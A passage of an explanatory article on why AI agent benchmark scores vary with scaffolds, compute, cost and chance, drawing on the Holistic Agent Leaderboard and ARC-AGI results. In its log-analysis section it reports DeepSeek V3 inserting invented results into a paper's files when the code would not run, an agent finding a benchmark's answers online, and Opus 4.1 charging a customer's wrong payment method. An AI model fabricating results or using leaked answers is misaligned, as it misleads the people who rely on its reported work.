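Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that, they let the agent solve tasks in ways that hadn't been possible with less. On a task that requires fitting a statistical model, for example, some language models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under a strict limit uses up the memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need far less memory. Which approach does better therefore depends on the memory limit, and two versions of a model may differ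 in which approach they take.

The effect on SWE-bench was smaller, with five times the memory raising the score by 1.54 points on 227 tasks with 10 attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. Terminal-Bench has since used Anthropic's method to set new limits for its version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors.

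Scores also vary by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. The same agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

The connection to the model can matter even more. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that many testers use. Epoch also found that some providers of open-weight models cut replies short or returned errors, and that providers served a newly released model noticeably worse than established ones. A new version tested in its first week may therefore score too low because of problems with the provider.

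### One common scaffold or the best for each

Testers can run every model in one common scaffold, or run each in the scaffold that suits it best. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, provides a direct comparison in CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It ran every model in Terminus-2, which offers only a command line, and also ran OpenAI's models in Codex, OpenAI's own programming agent. The last column gives the scores that the models' developers reported:

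| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not tested | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not tested | 51.6% |

Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in the common scaffold and trails it by 4.3 in the developers' own results. With 731 tasks, both gaps are probably more than two standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to have reversed the order. About 30% of these tasks are broken, but that doesn't explain why the order depends on the scaffold.

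The common scaffold also changes the gaps between OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model in its family, by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 and by 2.6 in Codex. CAIS reports that GPT-5.4 loses about 4 points when it moves from Codex to Terminus-2, while GPT-5 loses 25. The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 therefore looks about 21 points larger in the common scaffold. GPT-5 may depend more on the tools in Codex. If so, part of the improvement was in the ability to work without them.

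Using a common scaffold removes one difference between the models, costs less to run and is easier for others to repeat. It also prevents a developer from tuning a scaffold to the benchmark. But a common scaffold favours models whose training happened to suit it. Epoch tries to reduce this bias by providing editing tools in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's style.

Testing each model in its best scaffold comes closer to measuring capability and to testing what customers buy. But a developer will usually search harder for a good scaffold for its newest model. Searching also inflates the score. If the same agent's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a tester who tries ten equally good scaffolds once each and reports the best result gains about 2.3 points by luck.

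A product's scaffold may also use a second model. Claude Code, for instance, uses the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for some steps, and SWE-rebench, another programming benchmark, suggests this as a reason Claude Code ranks differently from Claude Opus 4.5 in a plain scaffold. Claude Code's score is then a fair measure of the product but not of Opus.

The common scaffold is a better starting point for comparing two versions, but one scaffold isn't enough. Also running both versions in the developer's own scaffold takes four sets of runs instead of two, but it shows whether the gap depends on the scaffold. If the newer version leads by a similar margin in both, the scaffold is unlikely to be the cause of the lead. If the gap changes by 21 points, as it does between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, a single figure for the improvement would be misleading.

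## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Few testers pay to run their models in more than one scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues did so on a large scale in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), running nine models on nine benchmarks for a total of 21,730 attempts at about $40,000. They also recorded the price of each run and kept complete logs of what the agents did. Newer models have overtaken the 2025 models they tested, but other researchers have since used the published results to estimate how much of an agent's score is due to the model.

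The nine benchmarks cover four kinds of work:

- Web use: Online Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites), AssistantBench (33 time-consuming searches) and GAIA (165 questions that need web search and other tools).
- Science: CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing the results of 45 papers from their code), ScienceAgentBench (102 data analyses) and SciCode (65 research programming problems).
- Programming: SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 tasks) and USACO (307 competition problems).
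- Customer service: the airline part of τ-bench (50 tasks).

For most benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues used a scaffold earlier researchers had built for it. They also wrote a generalist scaffold with the same tools on every benchmark, and compared it with the specialised scaffolds on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench. On Online Mind2Web they compared two web scaffolds, Browser-Use and SeeAct. Most results come from a single run, because repeating the expensive runs would have cost thousands of dollars per model.

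### Score and price together

On average, a run of ScienceAgentBench cost $13 and a run of Online Mind2Web cost more than $450. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with 10 and 40 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers left Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected testing it to cost about $20,000.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares score and price by drawing a Pareto frontier for each benchmark. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, and no random mix of other agents, scores higher for the same money. Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on one of the eight benchmarks it ran on. GPT-5 and the small reasoning model o4-mini (at low effort) each reached it on four of nine, and Gemini 2.0 Flash on seven.

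A very cheap agent can be on the frontier without being much use. Gemini 2.0 Flash is on the SciCode frontier with a score of 1.5% because its run cost 12 cents. The frontier also changes when prices change, and the price of OpenAI's o3 had fallen by 80% since its release. When Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens instead of dollars, Opus 4.1 reached the frontier on three benchmarks instead of one.

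The scaffold affects the cost as much as the model does. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in SeeAct scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use scored 40.0% for $1,577.

### More reasoning, about the same accuracy

Kapoor and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort and report in their summary that higher effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. The count behind this is 21 of 36 comparisons, but it includes ties. They don't list the 36 comparisons, but the scores in their appendix that fit the description give 17 falls, 4 ties and 15 rises:

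| Model | Effort levels | Lower | Same | Higher | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | low, high | 4 | 2 | 6 | +4.1 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | none, high | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | none, high | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none, high | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.4 points |
| All | | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 points |

Higher effort therefore made almost no difference on average, which is still surprising given how much reasoning helped on planning problems and mazes. One reason may be that the "high" setting allowed the Claude models relatively little reasoning. The software that connected them to the scaffolds capped reasoning at 4,096 tokens, far below the 64,000 tokens per attempt in Apple's puzzle study. OpenAI doesn't disclose what its effort levels mean, so "high" on o4-mini and "high" on Claude aren't the same setting.

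High effort also had one very large effect that the average doesn't show. On USACO, where each task is a self-contained algorithmic problem, it raised o4-mini's score from 30.9% to 58.0%, about seven standard errors. The largest fall was on τ-bench, where Opus 4.1 dropped from 54% to 32%. With 50 tasks, that is 2.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce about one difference that large among 36 comparisons.

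Still, all three models that ran on τ-bench scored lower with high effort. The two Claude models also cost about a fifth less to run that way, so they probably used fewer tokens in total despite the extra reasoning. They may have finished in fewer steps, which one could check in the logs.

### Newer models with lower scores

Three of the nine models make a useful series. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. All three ran in the same 12 combinations of benchmark and scaffold:

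| Benchmark (scaffold) | GPT-4.1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (Browser-Use) | 17.4% | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (CORE-Agent) | 33.3% | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| CORE-Bench Hard (generalist) | 22.2% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| GAIA (Open Deep Research) | 50.3% | 32.7% | 62.8% |
| Online Mind2Web (Browser-Use) | 36.3% | 29.0% | 32.0% |
| Online Mind2Web (SeeAct) | 30.3% | 39.0% | 42.3% |
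| SciCode (tool-calling) | 1.5% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| ScienceAgentBench (Self-Debug) | 24.5% | 33.3% | 30.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (SWE-Agent) | 44.0% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (generalist) | 2.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| τ-bench airline (generalist) | 16.0% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| USACO (Episodic + Semantic) | 45.0% | 46.2% | 69.7% |

GPT-5 trails GPT-4.1 in three rows and o3 in four, but none of these seven deficits reaches two standard errors if the scores are treated as independent. GPT-5's leads on USACO are over 20 points and six standard errors. A reader who looked only at AssistantBench, SciCode and ScienceAgentBench would conclude from gaps of one to three tasks that o3 was the better model. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 also cost $42, compared with $15 for o3.

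On GAIA, in the same scaffold and without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% and its successor, Opus 4.1, scored 28.5%. The difference is more than five standard errors, too large to be chance. A real loss of ability is unlikely, because Opus 4.1 was 4 to 10 points ahead of Opus 4 in the three other settings where both ran without extended reasoning. Opus 4's own GAIA score varied just as much in the generalist scaffold, from 30.3% without extended reasoning to 64.8% with it. The low scores probably came from a problem in how the models and scaffolds worked together, and finding it would require reading the logs and repeating the runs.

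The two SWE-bench rows show the same problem more clearly. With SWE-Agent, o3 solved 23 of the 50 tasks, but with the generalist scaffold it solved none, at a cost of $586.

### Shortcuts and faults in the logs

Kapoor and colleagues had 21,730 logs, too many to read by hand, so they used Docent, a tool in which a language model reads the logs and flags specified behaviour. It covered 1,634 logs from AssistantBench, SciCode and CORE-Bench. When people checked samples of the flagged runs, 87% to 100% of the flags were correct. This check doesn't measure how many cases the tool missed.

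Some agents took shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent came across the answer online, in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to find which restaurant open at 11 pm on Wednesdays was closest to a park in Connecticut. It found the question in a public dataset, with the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the dataset appeared to be for testing AI systems. On CORE-Bench, DeepSeek V3 couldn't get a paper's code to run, so it edited the file to include invented results.

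The cases where agents found the benchmark's answers can't have affected the AssistantBench ranking much. There were eight in 396 attempts (twelve runs of 33 tasks), or about 2%, and in some of them the agent didn't use what it had found. Technical obstacles, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, were far more common. Agents met them in 56% of failed AssistantBench attempts and 2% of successful ones. Kapoor and colleagues point out that without the obstacle, an agent might still have failed by making a mistake later.

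Agents on AssistantBench also received conflicting instructions. The benchmark's instructions told them not to guess and to return an empty answer if they couldn't find the information, while the scaffold's told them to mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Claude Opus 4 sometimes marked the attempt as unsuccessful but added an explanation of what was missing, which the grader counted as a wrong answer. Opus 4.1 often declined to answer even after finding the right information, because it wasn't certain. It scored 7.3%, while the older and cheaper Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16.7%. At least part of that gap comes from how cautiously the two models interpreted an instruction.

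The most serious fault was in the official software for τ-bench. By analyzing the logs, Kapoor and colleagues found that the worked examples in its "few-shot" scaffold included airline tasks from the test. They discarded the scores from these runs, on which they had already spent about $1,000. They also found failures that would have been costly in real use. In one, Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000. The benchmark gives such an attempt zero, the same score as an attempt in which the agent does nothing, so two versions with equal scores can differ in how much harm their failures would do.

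### Splitting a score into its sources

On Online Mind2Web, which of two models looks better can depend entirely on the scaffold:

| Model | Browser-Use | SeeAct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5 | 32.0% | 42.3% | 37.2% |
| Average | 36.0% | 39.5% | 37.8% |

The two models are about 1 point apart on average, and SeeAct is 3.5 points better than Browser-Use. If these two effects simply added, Sonnet would have scored 36.6% in Browser-Use and GPT-5 35.4%. Sonnet actually scored 3.4 points more and GPT-5 3.4 points less. This 3.4-point deviation is the interaction between model and scaffold, and it is much larger than the average difference between the models.

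Hardy and colleagues made the same kind of split for the whole leaderboard, which by then held 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds. They used generalizability theory, a branch of educational statistics that separates, for example, a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions and the strictness of the examiner. Since each attempt either succeeds or fails, they model the log-odds of success, where p is its probability:

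log(p/(1 − p)) = baseline + model + scaffold + task + (model × scaffold) + (model × task) + (scaffold × task)

The analysis estimates how much each term varies. The reliability of a ranking of models is then the share of the variance in their measured standing that comes from lasting differences between them:

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MS/s + V_MT/t + V_E/(s × t))

- V_M is the variance between models, averaged over all tasks and scaffolds.
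- V_MS is the model-by-scaffold variance, which is large if some models suit one scaffold and others suit another.
- V_MT is the model-by-task variance, which is large if models differ in which tasks they can solve.
- V_E is the residual, which includes luck in a single attempt. The logistic model fixes it at π²/3, or about 3.29.
- s is the number of scaffolds and t is the number of tasks.

The formula leaves out task difficulty and the average quality of a scaffold, because an effect that is equal for every model doesn't change their order.

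Suppose V_M is 1, V_MS is 0.5 and V_MT is 1. With 50 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is

R = 1/(1 + 0.5 + 1/50 + 3.29/50) = 1/1.586 = 0.63

Other designs with the same variances give:

| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, 1 scaffold | 50 | 0.63 |
| 100 tasks, 1 scaffold | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited tasks, 1 scaffold | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 50 | 0.74 |
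| 50 tasks, 2 scaffolds | 100 | 0.77 |

Adding tasks shrinks only the last two terms in the denominator, which are already small. Reducing the 0.5 for model and scaffold requires another scaffold. In this example, splitting 50 attempts between two scaffolds makes the ranking more reliable than running an unlimited number of tasks in one.

### Agents and the models inside them

Someone who wants to buy a finished agent has a different question. If a model works especially well in its scaffold, the buyer gets that benefit, so it counts as signal. With V_S for the variance between scaffolds and V_ST for the scaffold-by-task variance, the reliability of a ranking of whole agents is

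R = (V_M + V_S + V_MS) / (V_M + V_S + V_MS + (V_MT + V_ST + V_E)/t)

If V_S is 0.5 and V_ST is 1, the example with 50 tasks gives a reliability of 2/(2 + 5.29/50), or 0.95, for ranking agents. The same data give a reliability of only 0.63 for ranking models.

On seven of the nine real benchmarks, the gap is even wider:

| Benchmark | Whole agents | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
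| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

If the effects follow bell curves, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.148 would put two randomly chosen competitors in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reliability of 0.841 would raise this to about 87%, and the figures for whole agents correspond to 92% to 98%.

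Unlimited tasks would add at most 0.097, with the largest gain on τ-bench. That estimate needs some caution because Hardy and colleagues list the few-shot scaffold as one of the three used for this benchmark. Unless someone had fixed the leaked examples by then, part of the variation reflects how much each model gained from seeing test tasks.

The leaderboard's original scores are consistent with the highest and lowest values in the table. Counting each reasoning setting as a separate model, ten models ran in both scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, and the correlation between their rankings in the two scaffolds is about 0.04. On CORE-Bench, where 14 models ran in both scaffolds, the correlation is about 0.80.

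The low values are uncertain because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues also calculate how well two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the order of the models. For Online Mind2Web, the estimate is 0.151, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. In the original study, only one model ran in a second scaffold on USACO, so the USACO figure depends heavily on the statistical assumptions.

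The scaffolds aren't a random sample either. Most benchmarks have one specialised scaffold and one general one, and the general one can be a poor choice. o3 solved 23 SWE-bench tasks in one scaffold and none in the other, and nobody who had seen those results would use the second. If capability means success in some reasonable scaffold, such a failure is weak evidence about the model's capability, and including it makes the ranking of models look less dependable than a careful tester could make it.

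Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. If the models in the example were more alike, with a V_M of 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with 50 tasks and one scaffold would fall from 0.63 to 0.30, even though the benchmark was the same. Leading models of the same period tend to have similar scores, so a benchmark that could easily separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 may fail to separate two leading models from 2026.

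Hardy and colleagues recommend spreading the tasks over several benchmarks for a ranking that covers many kinds of work. With the same number of tasks, they project a reliability of 0.75 for all nine benchmarks together and 0.44 for a single one. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost around $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

### Stable rankings and unstable scores

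*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), a study of largely the same data, seems to contradict this. It found that rankings stay fairly stable when the scaffold changes, but absolute scores do not. The study tested whether running fewer tasks would give the same result, using seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks and Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 33 scaffolds in all.

The method keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% in earlier attempts. A task that all agents solve, or all fail, can't show which is more capable. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the task's pass rate, so it is highest at 50%. The filter removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

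Ndzomga then tested whether results on the selected tasks predict an agent's result on the full benchmark. In the hardest test for scaffolds, the selection used every scaffold but one, and the prediction was for agents in the one left out. The study measured two things:

- Rank correlation, which compares the predicted and actual order of the agents. With the best selection method, it stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 in every test.
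- R², which measures how accurately the method predicts the scores themselves. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than giving every agent the average score. It fell from 0.90 in the easiest test to 0.65 when the scaffold was new.

On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative for a new scaffold, but the rank correlation stayed above 0.90. Hardy and colleagues found model rankings least reliable on this benchmark.

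Both results can hold because the two studies compare different rankings. Suppose a tester picks tasks using only the Browser-Use results, then runs those tasks in SeeAct. GPT-5 comes first in SeeAct on the full benchmark, and it will probably come first on the selected tasks too. The short test would then reproduce the order of the agents in SeeAct, even though GPT-5 comes sixth of the ten models in Browser-Use. Each agent in Ndzomga's test keeps its own scaffold throughout, so the finding matches the high reliability of whole agents but doesn't show what happens when a model moves from one scaffold to another.

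The correlations are also somewhat inflated because the selected tasks are part of the full benchmark and both scores use the same attempts. Even if all agents were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the score on a random half of the tasks would correlate at about 0.7 with the score on all of them. A new set of runs would be a stricter test.

Scores are less stable than rankings because a better scaffold can raise every agent's score without changing their order. Effects that cancel out of the formula for rankings, such as task difficulty and the average quality of the scaffold, count as error in the scores themselves. Hardy and colleagues estimated the reliability of scores separately and found it lower than that of rankings on all nine benchmarks, and near zero on several. A claim that a new model has passed a fixed threshold, such as 50% on a given benchmark, is therefore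 harder to support than a claim that it beats the old model in the same scaffold.

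## Comparing models at equal cost

A year before the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, some of the same researchers showed in *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2024) why an agent's score should be reported with its cost. They tested agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and found that asking GPT-4 again after a failed attempt did at least as well as several elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much.

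### Retrying on HumanEval

In the version of HumanEval they used, each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent can run before it submits its program. Other tests then decide the score. The study covered three published agents. When a program fails an example test, LDB looks for the fault by following the program as it runs. Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS explores several possible solutions as branches of a tree. Kapoor and colleagues compared these agents with three simple strategies:

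- Retry: ask GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when a program passes the example tests.
- Warming: do the same, but raise the temperature from 0 to 0.5 along the way so that the replies vary more.
- Escalation: start with a very cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and move on to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4 only when a program fails.

The table gives averages over five runs, in order of cost:

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
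|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one attempt | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-3.5 | 80.2% | $0.63 |
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming with GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry with GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS with GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB with GPT-4 scored 0.1 points higher than warming and cost 2.6 times as much. LATS with GPT-4 scored slightly lower than a single GPT-4 attempt and cost 70 times as much. Extra attempts alone produce almost all of LDB's gain over a single GPT-4 attempt (93.3% against 89.6%), though a reader who saw only those two scores would probably credit the debugging. Kapoor and colleagues say that debugging and reflection may still help on harder tasks, such as those in SWE-bench.

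GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 by almost 16 points with one attempt each, but cost about 40 times as much. The study didn't test plain retries with GPT-3.5, so we don't know how well it would do with GPT-4's budget. But LATS running on GPT-3.5 cost almost five times as much as GPT-4 and still scored 9 points lower. LATS uses money inefficiently, so this isn't conclusive, but it suggests that GPT-4's lead wasn't due only to its higher cost.

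### The cost-accuracy frontier

The cost-accuracy frontier is the Pareto frontier that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard also uses, which compares each agent with random mixes of agents as well as with single ones. Suppose someone sends a randomly chosen share w of the problems to agent B and the rest to agent A. If c is an agent's cost and a its accuracy, the mix has

cost = (1 − w)c_A + w·c_B

accuracy = (1 − w)a_A + w·a_B

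A single GPT-4 attempt is 1.6 points below the frontier, even though no agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate. It costs $1.93 and scores 89.6%. Sending 76% of the problems to warming and 24% to escalation costs the same (0.24 × $0.27 + 0.76 × $2.45 = $1.93) and scores 91.2% (0.24 × 85.0% + 0.76 × 93.2%).

The frontier runs from GPT-3.5 through escalation to warming, and it flattens quickly. Moving from GPT-3.5 to escalation adds 11 points for 22 cents, while moving from escalation to warming adds 8 points for another $2.18. LDB with GPT-4 costs $3.91 more than warming and scores 0.1 points higher, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

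### Four scores for o3

In December 2024, OpenAI had a preview of its reasoning model o3 tested on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in this benchmark shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. GPT-4o had scored 5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, reports results for 100 private puzzles at two levels of compute:

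| | 6 samples per puzzle | 1,024 samples per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Cost per puzzle, at later prices | $27 | $4,560 |

The larger run used about 172 times as much compute and scored 12 points higher. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the extra compute went to more samples rather than longer reasoning in each one. ARC Prize notes that a person would solve the puzzles for about $5 each.

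ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium on the same kind of private puzzles. At medium effort, o3 returned no answer for 7 of the 100 puzzles, but solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

At high effort, o3 answered only 37 puzzles and got 82% of those right. That figure overstates its accuracy, because the first answers returned tended to be for the easier puzzles. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give about 30%, which probably understates it. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

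The smaller budget may not explain the whole fall from 87.5% to 53%, because OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview. The released model could process images, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products. The preview had trained on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, while the released model hadn't trained on them directly. ARC Prize had no version of the preview without this training, so nobody outside OpenAI could measure how much it helped.

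No single figure therefore measures "the capability of o3". The preview's score of 87.5% is the best evidence of what it could do, and even that may be too low, since nobody tried a larger budget. The same model scored 75.7% on a budget that some users might consider. The model that customers could buy in 2025 was a different one, and its best complete result, 53%, is a lower bound on its capability.

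### One run at three prices

OpenAI hadn't set a price for o3-preview, so ARC Prize had to estimate its costs and revised them twice. In the original version, as quoted by Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, the smaller run cost $6,677 on a set of 400 public puzzles. It used 111 million tokens, which implies a price of about $60 per million. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which was ten times as high. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80. Applying these prices to the private puzzles gives:

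| Date of the price | Per million tokens | Per puzzle, 6 samples | Per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | about $60 | $20 | $3,400 |
| March 2025 | about $600 | $200 | $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

*ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the benchmark's successor, quotes $200 and a lower estimate of $20,000. The runs had not changed, but at the March 2025 price the smaller one would have cost $20,000 for the 100 private puzzles, twice the limit for the public leaderboard on which it had taken first place.

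Prices also change quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025, and estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 3, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. But the price of running the leading models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year, because they were bigger and generated more reasoning text.

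To see how much of the progress came with higher spending, they fitted two equations to the log-odds of the scores, written as logit(score):

logit(score) = a + b × time

logit(score) = a′ + b′ × time + d × log(price of the run)

If b′ is much smaller than b, much of the rise in scores came with higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, progress at a fixed price was about half as fast as progress overall. Spending mattered much less on mathematics and SWE-bench Verified. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the same models would have scored lower on a smaller budget.

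### ARC-AGI in 2026

By about June 2026, the o3-preview record had become cheap to match. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort, for 67 cents per puzzle. That is slightly better than o3-preview's 87.5%, at about 1/6,800 of the cost. The ratio is so large partly because o3-preview took 1,024 samples, a very inefficient way to gain 12 points.

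On the harder ARC-AGI-2, three results happen to have similar prices. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition:

| Model | Tested | Cost per puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | April 2025 | $2.52 | 2.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | $2.20 | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium effort | about June 2026 | $2.39 | 71.7% |

Opus 4.8 scored 34 points higher than Opus 4.5 and cost 19 cents more. At low effort, it cost $1.68, less than Opus 4.5, and still scored much higher, at 62.2%. Higher spending therefore can't explain the improvement.

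ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the agent has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports the total cost in two scaffolds. The standard scaffold carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. OpenAI's scaffold, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Adapter: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: cost |
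|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The highest effort setting cost the least in both scaffolds, probably because a model that reasons less before each move makes more moves, and each move adds to the cost. Lowering the effort setting therefore does not necessarily lower the cost, and a tester who wants to compare models at equal cost has to measure what each run costs.

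The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different scaffolds. In the standard scaffold, Astra's lead is still very large, but it is 55 points rather than 92.

Several leading models now have the same score on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version of the benchmark, so cost is the main remaining difference between them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from June to November 2026 with exactly 98.5%, including GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and three Gemini 4 models. Scores differ on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-6.2 leads with 95.8%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 94.2% and Fable 5.2 with 93.8%.

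### Equal dollars or equal tokens

Comparing models at equal dollars shows a buyer which model will do the most work for a given sum today. Kapoor and colleagues argue that dollars are the right unit for choosing a product but a poor one for studying models, since prices change and some companies can offer lower prices because of their size. In April 2024, for example, the newest GPT-4 snapshot cost $10 per million input tokens, while the June 2023 snapshot still cost $30. A price cut for either would have changed an equal-dollar comparison without changing the models. The researchers recommend publishing token counts as well, so that readers can recalculate the costs later.

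Giving each model the same number of tokens shows which one uses them better. The result doesn't depend on prices, so this comparison is better for tracking progress over several years. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used this method in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

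A large model uses more computation per token than a small one, so two models can use the same number of tokens but different amounts of computation. Token counts can also depend on the scaffold. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can organise scattered information, warns that its counts aren't fully comparable for this reason. On one family of its tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.2 points below GPT-6.1 Sol with about a fifth of the tokens. On another, Sol scored 27.1 points higher than Sonnet with about four times as many tokens. An equal-token test might reverse the first result, and it would be needed to tell how much of Sol's lead in the second came from the extra tokens.

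### The budget where the score stops rising

A third method raises each model's token limit until more tokens stop improving its score. This comes closest to measuring capability, because a model doesn't fail a task just because it ran out of tokens. It is a poor guide to value for money, since one model may need a hundred times as many tokens as another.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for this point by testing three successive versions each of Claude Opus and GPT-5 on five benchmarks. They also used AISI's existing results from two cybersecurity tests. They ran every model in the same ReAct scaffold, which summarised earlier steps when the history grew too long. Models could submit more than one answer, and in half of the attempts the models were told whether each answer was correct.

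For every budget t, the researchers calculated the share of attempts that had produced a correct answer within t tokens. To check whether this curve had levelled off at the largest budget B, they measured its final slope:

g = [score(B) − score(B/2)] / log₁₀(2)

The slope g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. The study treats a slope below 1 as a plateau. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 63% with 10 million, g is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10, so the curve is still rising.

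How much a larger budget helped depended on the benchmark. The table compares the upper end of each benchmark's usual budget with the study's limit:

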